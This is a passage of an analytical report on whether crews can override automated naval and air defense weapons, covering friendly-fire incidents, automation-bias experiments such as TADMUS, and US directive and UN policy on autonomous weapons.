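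The second pair headed for *Coventry*. This time *Broadsword* had a lock and was waiting for the aircraft to come within range when *Coventry* turned across her bows. The tracker lost the target, and firing would have risked hitting *Coventry*. HMS Broadsword suggests that *Coventry* was probably turning to bring more of her own weapons to bear. Sea Wolf had worked correctly, but one crew's attempt to defend the ships had obstructed the other's.

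*Coventry*'s crew overrode part of their own system. Their tracking radar had held a lock only briefly, possibly on the island, but they fired a Sea Dart anyway, hoping to put the pilots off. Both pilots turned hard to avoid it, then turned back. Sixteen seconds after the launch, the leading pilot opened fire with his cannon. Meanwhile, a faulty sight was making the ship's main gun point too low. After it had fired three rounds into the sea, the crew stopped it and tried to correct the aim. They could stop the gun easily, but this did not help them because they needed it to fire accurately. Three bombs hit *Coventry*, and she capsized. Twenty of her crew died.

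The crews had also turned down help from two Sea Harrier fighters. The fighters were on their way to meet the first pair of attackers but were too far off, and *Broadsword* was confident that Sea Wolf could deal with the attack, so controllers told them to circle. They came closer as the second pair approached and were seconds from firing when the crews declined their help again. This was reasonable, since Sea Dart and Sea Wolf both appeared to be locked on and might have hit the Harriers, but it left the ships dependent on two systems that had each failed in the previous fortnight.

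### Phalanx: El Paso, Jarrett and Yugiri

In the three best-known accidents in which a Phalanx gun hit friendly forces, the evidence that the gun was firing by itself ranges from fairly good to none.

On October 11, 1989, the US cargo ship *El Paso* was on a gunnery exercise in the Atlantic with the amphibious assault ship *Iwo Jima* when projectiles from *El Paso*'s Phalanx killed *Iwo Jima*'s navigator and injured another sailor. In a widely repeated account, the gun had already hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with *Iwo Jima* in the line of fire. This is plausible because a falling drone keeps much of its forward speed, and a radar that measures motion cannot easily distinguish a wreck from a working aircraft.

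If that account is right, the gun was probably in automatic mode and continued after it had done what the crew wanted. But no published inquiry establishes which mode the crew had selected, who authorized the firing or whether anyone tried to stop it. Somebody must have made the gun ready to fire, and the people running the exercise could have kept *Iwo Jima* out of the area behind the target, which would also have protected the ship from a human gunner's misses.

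On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired two anti-ship missiles toward the battleship *Missouri*, which launched chaff to confuse them. One missile fell into the sea, and the British destroyer *Gloucester* shot down the other with Sea Dart. According to a 2000 US Defense Department report on depleted uranium, which Phalanx rounds contained, the Phalanx gun on the frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic target-acquisition mode, targeted the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit *Missouri*, two or three miles away, but injured nobody.

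The department's account includes no order to fire at the chaff and no attempt to stop the gun. *Jarrett*'s crew had authorized the shot only by choosing the gun's mode. A Phalanx burst is so short that a stop order could at best have prevented the next one, so the crew's real opportunity to prevent the shot came when they chose the mode. But with a missile in the air, an operator in manual mode might well have accepted the computer's recommendation to fire, since the gun's radar would have shown the same chaff.

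The case of the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* is different, because a person gave the order to fire. On June 4, 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, an American A-6E Intruder was towing a target for *Yugiri*'s crew to shoot at with Phalanx. The crew shot down the Intruder instead. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up.

When a Japanese gun accidentally shot down a U.S. aircraft, officials first suspected the machine. The Virginian-Pilot's *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter* (1996) quotes a Japanese official who thought a mechanical failure might be the cause. Other Japanese officials said the gun was supposed to have a program that prevented it from shooting down the aircraft. An automatic mistake seemed likely because the gun could be set to fire within two seconds of detecting a target.

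The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that the Japanese Defense Agency's investigation instead concluded in October that the gunnery officer had ordered the crew to fire before anyone had contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The investigators also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake. The reported findings do not identify the gun's mode or mention an attempt to stop it, but they establish that *Yugiri*'s gun fired after a human order, not without one.

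Officials disagreed about the length of the tow cable, which affects how easy the mistake was to avoid. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that American officials put the target about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said the cable was only 100 meters long. At the Intruder's speed of 340 knots, or about 175 meters per second, the target would have passed any given point at least 23 seconds after the aircraft on the longer cable, but just over half a second after it on the shorter one. The longer figure is more believable, because few aircrews would tow a target 100 meters behind them for a gun firing 50 rounds a second.

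The exercise was meant to test how quickly the crew could respond to an air threat, which gave the gunnery officer a reason to hurry when he should have waited. The target was 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, so he had time to ask the pilot for the aircraft's position.

### A control that moved to another console

An override can also fail because of its design. On August 21, 2017, the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a merchant tanker near Singapore. The Naval History and Heritage Command lists ten deaths, and the US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the collision in 2019. Shortly before the collision, the captain had told the watch to divide the helmsman's work so that he would only steer while a sailor at the next console controlled the propellers. The watch accidentally transferred the steering as well. When his wheel did nothing, the helmsman reported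 that he had lost steering, although the rudders were working and the other console controlled them. The system was in a backup mode in which one console could take the steering without the agreement of the sailor who had it. This is useful if that sailor's console breaks down, but it also let a sailor take control without knowing it. The watch then slowed only one propeller, which turned the ship further toward the tanker. They had about three minutes to work out what had happened, and regained control too late to avoid the collision. A weapon system with several consoles can have the same weakness, because an operator who doesn't know which console has control may try to override the system from the wrong one.

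### Patriot in 2003

Patriot crews had similar difficulty knowing what their system was about to do. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on March 23. Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, so the crew thought it was heading for them. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered threats from around the world, not just those Iraq might have had. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had no direct link to the wider air defense network.

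The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board considered them fully trained, but their training had focused on recognizing threats and taught them little about false alarms. The board also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Unusually, a delay alone would probably have helped in this case, even if the crew had learned nothing from outside the system. But they could not have known that, and if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile, waiting for a better classification might have killed them. To justify the delay, they needed to know how often the computer raised this alarm when there was no missile.

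In the second shootdown, on April 2, a Patriot battery fired at what appeared to be a ballistic missile, and its missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. In Scharre's account, the ballistic missile was a false track. An officer at the battalion's headquarters wanted the battery to be prepared and ordered it to bring its launchers to "ready". The battery's system was in automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready, although nobody had given an order to shoot.

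On this account, the headquarters officer had authority over the launchers and used it for a sensible purpose, but his order had an effect he did not intend because he did not know the battery's mode. If he had known, he might have left the launchers on standby, which would have kept the missiles on the ground. As with the steering aboard *John S. McCain*, the controls worked, but the person using them did not know how the rest of the system was set.

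John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since its early years, and the Army asked him to help explain the shootdowns. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the fullest account of his conclusions, he blamed both the designers and the Army. The designers had automated the engagement without thinking enough about what would be left for the crew to do. Earlier testing had shown that Patriot tended to misclassify tracks, but nobody had dealt with the problem properly or made sure that crews understood it.

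The Army then trained its crews mainly in fixed drills, as if they were still working the system by hand. Hawley thought this was the wrong preparation because an operator who supervises a mostly automatic system has to know when to doubt it, which takes more expertise than following the steps of an engagement. He also thought that people are poor at monitoring for long periods, as Bainbridge had argued twenty years before the shootdowns, so adding a person to the system did not by itself provide effective supervision.

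The Defense Science Board's 2005 review of Patriot reached a compatible view. It described a largely automatic way of operating and crews trained to trust the software. The review's figures help explain why this was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system had wrongly labelled only one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

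Crews who expected a massed missile attack had good reason to fire quickly, but most Patriot crews faced a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley's argument is strongest here, because crews could have learned from better training how different the two situations were. It is weaker at explaining what the crew that fired on the Tornado could have done that night. An expert crew would have had more reason to doubt the label, but still only a minute to check it and very little evidence to check it against.

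### How many operators could not override the machine

This section covers ten cases, counting *Broadsword*'s two engagements on May 25 separately. Some had several causes, so the table groups each case under the cause that most reduced the crew's control over the outcome.

| Main cause | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The crew tried to fire and the system would not | *Glasgow*; *Brilliant*; *Broadsword* against the first pair | 3 |
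| The settings or the firing area were unsuitable | *El Paso* (probably); *Jarrett* | 2 |
| People acted on wrong or missing information | *Yugiri*; *John S. McCain*; both Patriot shootdowns | 4 |
| Another ship moved into the line of fire | *Broadsword* against the second pair | 1 |

Only the first three cases strictly show operators who could not override the machine, and *Glasgow* counts only if her trouble was a fault rather than the normal limit of her radar. In all three, the crew wanted the weapon to fire. The evidence from the ten cases does not show any weapon continuing after an operator ordered it to stop.

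Under a looser definition, the two American Phalanx accidents might belong with the first three, which would raise the count to five. If nobody could have reacted before the burst ended, the operators had no usable override at that moment, whether or not they tried to intervene. But both crews could probably have prevented their accidents beforehand by choosing another mode or keeping the other ship clear of the gun.

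The most common problem in these cases was that someone with a working control had the wrong idea of what the target was, where it was, or what the system would do next. Acting too late was rarely the only cause. *John S. McCain*'s crew recovered control too late because they had misunderstood which console had it. The Tornado's attackers and *Yugiri*'s gunnery officer acted too early.

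## Controlled experiments on operators and machine advice

An inquiry can establish that a crew misjudged a target, but it cannot rerun the incident to test whether a different display would have helped. After the attack on *Stark* and the *Vincennes* shootdown, the US Navy began Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research program that could put many crews through the same simulated attack. The Office of Naval Research funded it through most of the 1990s.

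### Mistakes with the existing displays

The program's scenarios took place in crowded coastal waters, where an aircraft's behavior often fits more than one explanation. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, give altitude as an example. Officers generally do not regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more wary of one below 10,000, but many aircraft fly between the two. An officer with complete data would weigh about twelve variables, and two or three are rarely enough to tell whether an aircraft is a threat. Changes over time help but can also be ambiguous. A pilot who slows down at low altitude may be trying to aim a weapon or may have an innocent reason.

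The researchers first watched experienced teams work through such scenarios with the displays the fleet already used. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the errors caused by the limits of memory. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033. They remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or an approaching one as moving away. They also misremembered which track they had acted against. Some kept their first assessment of a track whatever they learned later.

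An officer aboard *Vincennes* had also reported a climbing aircraft as descending. The same confusion appeared in a simulator, so the older displays would probably have caused it even without a gun battle. However, the researchers had deliberately made the scenarios stressful.

Morrison and colleagues also cite an analysis of how captains and tactical action officers (TAOs) decide. In 87 percent of the exchanges about what was happening, the officers matched events to patterns they had seen before. In 12 percent, they built a story to explain events that fitted no familiar pattern. When choosing a response, they likewise recognized a tactic that the rules of engagement already provided 94 percent of the time. Matching is fast, but it works only if the officer has the facts right. An officer who wrongly remembers an aircraft as descending may reasonably match it to an attack.

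### A display of evidence for and against

To reduce these errors, the researchers built a prototype for the captain and the TAO. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe its six modules:

| Module | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track summary | One track's current position, course, speed and height, and whether the system assessed it as a threat |
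| Track history | The track's past height and range as a line on a graph, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Each planned action as a bar running from the earliest to the latest useful moment |
| Basis for assessment | The evidence for and against the system's assessment, and the assumptions it required |
| Comparison to normal values | Whether each reading fitted a typical threat or a typical harmless aircraft |
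| Track priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, the next action for each, and the latest alert |

Track history addressed the height problem by showing a climbing aircraft as a rising line on the graph. In a later version, the designers added an arrow beside the height to show whether it was increasing, steady or decreasing.

The response manager displayed something close to the decision window. It showed bars along a scale of distance from the ship, and a pointer moved along the scale as the aircraft approached. An officer could see whether there was still time to send another radio warning, or whether the last useful moment to launch decoys was near.

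The basis for assessment module was the most relevant to override. It listed supporting evidence, contrary evidence, and assumptions under separate headings. For example, an officer who accepted that a track was a threat might have to assume that it was carrying a weapon. On seeing this assumption, the officer could send a friendly aircraft to look and get information that the ship's system did not have.

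The lists, however, came from the ship's own data, so a military IFF reply wrongly attributed to an airliner, as happened aboard *Vincennes*, would have appeared as evidence of a threat.

The designers avoided a screen that mainly gave orders. Human factors specialists distinguish a *command display*, which tells the user what to do, from a *status display*, which shows the situation and leaves the user to decide. Hutchins and colleagues preferred status displays because an officer who sees only "engage" has to work backwards to find reasons why the order might be right. Officers who tried early versions also wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

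The prototype also reduced the need for talk. In one session the captain heard the TAO order a radio warning, glanced at the track history and saw why without asking. This saved time in a crowded scenario, but it may also have removed a check on the TAO's reasoning, because having to explain an order gives the TAO a chance to notice that the reason for it is poor.

### Eight teams with and without the prototype

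Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, concentrating on the captain and TAO in each. Every team ran four peacekeeping scenarios in a simulated combat information center, two with the usual displays alone and two with the prototype added, for a total of 32 runs. Each scenario had many tracks in a short time, and many were hard to identify. The researchers varied the order so that practice would not favor either condition.

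At set points the researchers stopped to ask each team which tracks mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. Other experts judged whether each team had taken the actions the rules of engagement required. The researchers also recorded and classified what team members said to one another.

| Measure | Result with the prototype | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|
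| Critical contacts identified early in the scenario | More | Significant |
| Critical contacts identified midway | More | Significant |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same | Not significant |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More | Significant |
| Warning aircraft, or pointing a fire control radar at them | No difference | Not significant |
| Messages that passed on sensor data | Fewer | Significant, t(15) = 2.16 |
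| Share of messages about critical contacts | Slightly larger | Not significant, t(15) = 0.96 |

"Significant" means that a difference this large would appear less than 5 percent of the time if the prototype had no effect. It does not show how large the benefit was. Morrison and colleagues report no effect sizes and present the percentages for contacts and actions in bar charts. For the sensor-data messages, the *t* value of 2.16 from 16 pairs of runs corresponds to a drop of about 0.54 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. But only eight teams took part, so each presumably supplied two pairs, and the evidence is weaker than 16 separate teams would have provided.

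The detailed results do not support a further benefit claimed in the abstract, that teams using the prototype sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation. The significant drop was in messages passing on sensor data. Clarifying messages, about a fifth of the total, showed no overall difference, though their subject changed. Teams using the prototype asked less about speed, height and radar signals, all of which it displayed, and slightly more about orders that gave an unclear or incorrect track number. That increase was not statistically significant, but it would be welcome if real, since a sailor who asks "which track?" may catch the kind of confusion that occurred aboard *Vincennes*.

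The results for identifying critical contacts are more convincing. The benefit appeared early and midway, when officers still had most of their options, but disappeared late, when the dangerous tracks were obvious on any display. One would expect this pattern if the prototype helped officers notice dangerous tracks sooner.

The results for defensive actions depend on a scoring method that had problems. Experts used a modified form of an index for rating air defense teams. Three years later, Johnston, Paris and Smith wrote in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that getting raters to agree adequately on that index was "a major challenge", and they redesigned both the index and the rater training. If the 1996 raters also disagreed, the measured difference between the conditions is less certain. The same researchers both designed and evaluated the prototype,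 and everybody in the room could see when a team was using it.

More defensive actions are an improvement only if the teams took them against the right tracks. The experiment showed that teams protected their ship sooner, but the published measures do not include how often they fired at friendly or neutral aircraft. The officers rated the basis for assessment module highly for avoiding such mistakes, which is encouraging, but these ratings are opinions about the display. Morrison and colleagues also do not describe any run in which the prototype gave a wrong threat assessment, so the experiment cannot show whether officers would have caught one.

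The officers rated the prototype at 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, but they frequently asked to be able to override its priorities and threat assessments. Morrison and colleagues attribute these requests to the way officers reason. An officer first settles one point, such as how urgent a track is, and then uses it to reach the next. If the machine gets the first point wrong and the officer cannot change it, the display is of little help with the rest.

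### Adding training

The program's last experiment combined the display with training. Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams using ordinary simulator displays with eight that also had the prototype display and about five and a half hours of training. The participants were officers at the Navy's Surface Warfare Officers School, and each team would face four 30-minute air defense scenarios set in the Persian Gulf. The researchers' 1999 paper describes the plan but does not report results.

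Part of the training used the prototype to replay a scenario, pausing at difficult moments. In one common problem, the rules required the team to confirm that an aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but by then it might already be close enough to fire at the ship. Less experienced students often handled this badly. In the replay, they could see where each aircraft had really been and discuss what they would do next time.

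This would give officers reliable feedback on whether they had judged a track correctly, which crews at sea rarely get. But because the trained teams also had the prototype, a better score would not show whether the training or the prototype had helped. Five teams had used the prototype without the training in 1998, which offers a partial comparison, although the researchers ran those sessions mainly to refine their procedures.

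### Wrong advice about a Tomahawk missile

An experiment that tests whether people catch a machine's mistakes has to include some. Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain included such mistakes in their work while helping to design controls for a new version of the Tomahawk, a missile that US warships fire at targets on land. An operator would be able to redirect the new missile to a different target in flight. If an enemy launcher appeared unexpectedly, someone would have to choose which missile to divert, possibly from as many as 128 in the air.

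Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, describe a test with 64 engineering students at the University of Virginia. Each student trained for about an hour and a half and passed a quiz that six other students failed. The students then made two decisions using a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to divert each missile. For one decision, the table also showed the computer's advice as circles ranking the three best candidates. For half of the students, this advice was wrong because they had received an intelligence report that the computer's formula could not take into account.

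The students decided significantly faster with the advice, and were equally fast whether it was right or wrong. The advice accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in decision time not explained by the other factors in the analysis, a large effect. Overall, the advice made no significant difference to how often they chose correctly (*p* = 0.222), but students who received wrong advice made significantly more mistakes than those who received right advice (*p* = 0.024).

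This pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The intelligence report, which the students had in front of them or in their briefing, contained the information they needed to reject the advice, but more of them chose the wrong missile anyway.

Another possible explanation is that the extra report the students with wrong advice had to consider made their problem harder, even without the computer. To separate the two causes, Cummings and Guerlain would have needed to compare students facing the same report with and without the wrong circles. They acknowledge that their test does not establish the cause. They also used a statistical test for paired answers, although the students with right and wrong advice appear to have been different people, so the figure of 0.024 may not be exact.

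The experiment resembled management by consent, because nothing happened until the student chose a missile. It did not test management by exception. Wrong advice would probably do more harm under that arrangement, because the computer would divert the wrong missile whenever a student ran out of time.

Cummings and Guerlain responded by dividing the task in their next design. The computer handled the part with definite answers, removing missiles that could not reach the target or carried the wrong warhead, and a person chose among the rest without a recommendation. But an operator who saw an empty space in the table still could not easily tell whether the computer had ruled that missile out correctly.

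They compare their result with a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no advice, those with correct advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse. Because the 2001 experiment included a group without advice, it is stronger evidence that bad advice itself does harm. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays unless the advice was perfectly reliable, and the designers of the TADMUS prototype had taken a similar approach.

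### Consent under time pressure

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested consent more directly and varied the time available. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents. During each descent, air traffic controllers gave an instruction, the aircraft's automated systems proposed how to carry it out, and the pilot could allow or refuse the proposed action.

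Every descent contained a conflict that the pilot ought to have caught, of one of two kinds. In some, the instruction contained goals that were incompatible. For example, a controller might ask for a height and a speed that the aircraft could not reach by the same point. In others, the instruction was sound but the automation was about to carry it out wrongly, for instance by dropping an earlier height limit. (Both examples are invented.)

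The pilots often missed the conflicts and let the machine proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly when the automation was going to carry out a sound instruction wrongly. A pilot can find incompatible goals by thinking about the instruction, but has to predict what the machine will do to find an error in how it carries the instruction out.

These results are the clearest experimental evidence that the power to refuse is not enough. The pilots were qualified professionals with a working control and full authority to use it, and the system needed their consent to act, which is the safer default. But they did not understand what they were approving. The battalion officer who ordered a Patriot battery's launchers to "ready" in 2003 made much the same mistake.

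An airliner's descent differs from an air attack in that the pilots had no enemy, and a ship's crew has more people who might notice a problem. The comparison is still useful because the experiment isolated the effect of time pressure. In the incidents that inquiries examine, shortage of time usually comes together with fatigue, noise and fear.

Supervisors under management by exception have a different problem, knowing when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem with working air traffic controllers, pilots and airline dispatchers, whom they prepared for a possible future system. In that system, aircraft would choose their own paths and the controller would act only when something went wrong. Early on, the controller would have little evidence that intervention was necessary, but waiting for better evidence would leave little time to fix the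 problem. The battle watch captain who said nothing for five minutes during the *Gettysburg* shootings was in a similar position, although he had much stronger evidence available than a controller usually would.

### Why the results differ

The TADMUS officers did better with a machine's help, while the Tomahawk students became faster but no more accurate. The simplest explanation is that the TADMUS prototype mainly organized evidence, while the Tomahawk aid mainly gave an answer. But the tests also differed, because half of those who received advice in the Tomahawk study were given bad advice. If the TADMUS researchers had included a false threat assessment in half of their runs, their officers might have done worse.

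Expertise probably explains less than one might expect. Students with 90 minutes of training may trust a computer more readily than naval officers do. Morrison and colleagues thought that inexperienced officers might gain more from the prototype, because experts already concentrated on the critical contacts without it. But the airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study were experts and still missed many conflicts. A separate 1993 TADMUS study, cited by Hutchins and colleagues, found that trained air defense personnel were prone to several common biases, including looking mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed.

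Whether the person can check the advice in the time available seems to matter more. An expert can recognize a suspicious flight path because the display shows it, but has little advantage when the error is hidden in how the machine will carry out a command. Experience helps there only if it includes learning how the machine behaves, which is close to what John Hawley recommended for Patriot crews.

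Feedback also differs. An operator who learns after each decision whether the advice was right can adjust how far to trust it. The Tomahawk students each saw the advice only once, so their result is weak evidence of what an operator would do after a hundred decisions. By then, trust could have risen or fallen. If the advice was usually right, the operator would have good reason to check it less often, and would then be less likely to catch the rare mistake.

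All of these experiments are old, and their machines used fixed rules. None used the kind of AI system that could now advise an officer in written sentences. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, deals more directly with AI, but part of its evidence still comes from older machines. It concludes from a case study of Airbus and Boeing cockpits that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. This finding agrees with Olson and Sarter, but the case study does not test how people respond to AI advice.

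The older results may not hold for a system that gives reasons for its recommendations. An officer might find an error in the reasons, or the reasons might make a wrong recommendation more convincing. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving equally well-written reasons for right and wrong recommendations and comparing how often officers rejected each. The experiment would need wrong recommendations to show whether the reasons helped officers catch errors, and not only whether officers liked them.

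### What an approval rate can show

An operator should approve nearly everything a very reliable machine recommends. A high approval rate, which critics of human oversight sometimes point to, can therefore reflect either a reliable machine or careless checking.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 recommendations and one in 1,000 is wrong, so there are 100 errors. The table compares three invented operators.

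| Operator | Right recommendations rejected | Wrong recommendations rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks perfectly | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Rejects 100 at random | 99.9 on average | 0.1 on average | 99.9% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first two operators have the same approval rate, although one catches every error and the other catches almost none. The third approves every error, but has an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point higher. To tell these operators apart, a navy would have to know which recommendations were wrong and count how many of those each operator rejected.

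Because operators make mistakes when they check recommendations, approving all of them can be the sensible choice. Suppose 100 of 100,000 recommendations are wrong, and an operator who examines every one catches 90 percent of the wrong ones but also rejects 1 percent of the right ones. The operator prevents 90 errors and creates 999 new ones. Checking then does more good than harm only if approving a wrong recommendation is more than about 11 times as bad as rejecting a right one, which is more likely on a peacetime patrol than in a missile attack.

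The operator in this example approves 98.9 percent of recommendations, fewer than the operator who rejects them at random. Someone who judged the two by how often they disagreed with the machine would correctly conclude that the first operator was checking more, but could not tell from the rate whether the checking was worthwhile.

A navy can measure how well an operator checks a machine's recommendations by inserting known errors into exercises. About 20 errors would usually be enough to distinguish an operator who catches half of them from one who catches nine in ten. But if errors are much more frequent than in real service, operators may notice and become more suspicious than they would be at sea. Keeping to the real rate makes the measurement slow. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, an operator who judged 50 on each watch would need about 400 watches to encounter 20 errors.

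## Rules on human control, and who is held responsible

The US military's main policy on automated weapons requires designers to leave room for human judgment, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It has looser rules for weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden attack. Some researchers argue that in practice such arrangements leave operators with little control and much of the blame, but the naval record supports only part of that argument.

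### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), when few militaries had any policy on the subject. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on January 25, 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core of the policy stayed the same. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the revision clarified the policy without changing it substantially.

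Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the United Nations explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon. The 2012 policy never used the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

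This flexibility makes sense because a rule that a person must approve every shot might work for a crew with 52 seconds to decide, but could lead to the sinking of a ship whose crew has three. But a standard that adjusts to the time available does not give designers a minimum acceptable time.

The standard requires judgment but not an override, so a captain who approves an Aegis doctrine statement in port could also reasonably claim to have met it, even if nobody can stop the missile later.

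The directive is more specific about equipment. It requires designers to make the controls understandable to trained operators, show them the system's status, and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

These requirements address real failures. In 2003, an officer ordered a Patriot battery's launchers to "ready" without knowing what mode the battery was in, which is something a status display should show. But the directive sets no minimum time for operators to decide and does not require them to have any evidence from outside the system. A weapon could therefore comply and still leave its operator unable to discover that a track has been misidentified.

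### The exemption for ship and base defenses

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The 2012 version referred to a "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new definition omits the word "human", but this has little effect because the new version defines an operator as a person.

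With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator chooses the target or a specific group of targets. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself, but its operator must be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. By these definitions, a Phalanx gun is operator-supervised in automatic mode and is used much like a semi-autonomous weapon in manual mode. Just Security describes a similar case, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole attack but whose operators still make the final decision.

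Senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review if they defend a crewed ship or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirements for testing and human judgment.

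The 2012 version did not allow these exempt weapons to select people as targets, and the 2023 version limits them to "materiel", such as missiles, aircraft and boats. This limit does not protect the people inside the target. A crewed fighter is materiel, so shooting one down after mistaking it for a cruise missile would not have broken this particular limit.

In 2023 the department extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. A sailor who supervises a gun on an uncrewed vessel may be many miles away and depend on a radio link to stop it. If the link fails, the sailor cannot stop the gun. The argument that the exemption protects a crew that could not otherwise react in time is also weaker, because no crew is aboard.

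The condition requires that an operator be able to stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, but a short Phalanx burst is over before an operator can react. Whether the gun meets the condition therefore depends on how much damage a single burst might do, which depends on what is behind the target.

### The update ordered in 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review the policy every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was September 3. As of early October, the January 2023 version appears to be the latest public text, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has finished a replacement.

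The memorandum calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This definition also includes no time limit. A crew that changed the settings after seeing its missile hit a friendly aircraft would have monitored the outcome and corrected the system, but too late to save the pilot.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth with concerns that a rapid update might shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new version would prevent automated systems from firing on US personnel (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). In July a Senate panel approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026), but a panel's approval does not make them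 law.

### The UN talks and existing ship defenses

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They have not agreed on a new treaty, although the UN had hoped for one by 2026. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement over definitions. The expert group conducting the talks decides by consensus and is due to report to a conference of the convention's members in November 2026.

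For now, the talks place no new limits on existing ship defenses. The draft text that the group discussed in 2025 describes an autonomous weapon broadly enough to include Phalanx in automatic mode, but it would not necessarily ban the gun. Under the draft, states would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restrict other autonomous weapons through measures such as limits on targets, area and duration. Phalanx already works within limits of this kind, since it fires at fast objects close to the ship while its crew has the mode switched on.

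Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, argue against applying one standard of human control to everything from a weapon that hunts for targets among civilians to a system that intercepts incoming rockets. They think milder control might be enough for some defensive systems in very limited settings.

### Bode and Watts on air defense

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think exceptions like this one have already done harm. Their study, *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), argues that states have gradually accepted a smaller role for the operators of air defense systems, and that this lowers the standard for newer weapons. At least 89 militaries use such systems. Yet the UN debate has mostly been about future weapons, on the assumption that people already control existing weapons well enough.

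The two researchers used two kinds of evidence. They compiled a catalogue of the automated features in 28 air defense systems from around the world. They also examined four sets of failures:

- the *Vincennes* shootdown of 1988
- the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014
- the loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020
- the Patriot friendly-fire incidents

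From these they conclude that human control has become "meaningless" in two ways. Operators cannot deliberate properly because the systems are too fast, complex and demanding. Their role has also shrunk over time, as designers automated one task after another and left people to supervise.

Bode and Watts call the result an emerging norm, meaning a shared understanding of what is appropriate. They believe it grew out of everyday practice and that policymakers never stated it openly. As a remedy, they propose a treaty with three conditions for each targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system works and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and be able to examine the machine's choice critically. They must also be able to abort the attack.

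The conditions fit the naval evidence well. *Gettysburg*'s watch did not know that IFF was faulty, so it failed the condition about understanding the system's weaknesses. It also knew too little about the aircraft's return plan to meet the condition about understanding the situation. Like the four tests of an override, the conditions cover much more than whether the operator has a button. Bode and Watts also warn that better training is necessary but won't solve the whole problem.

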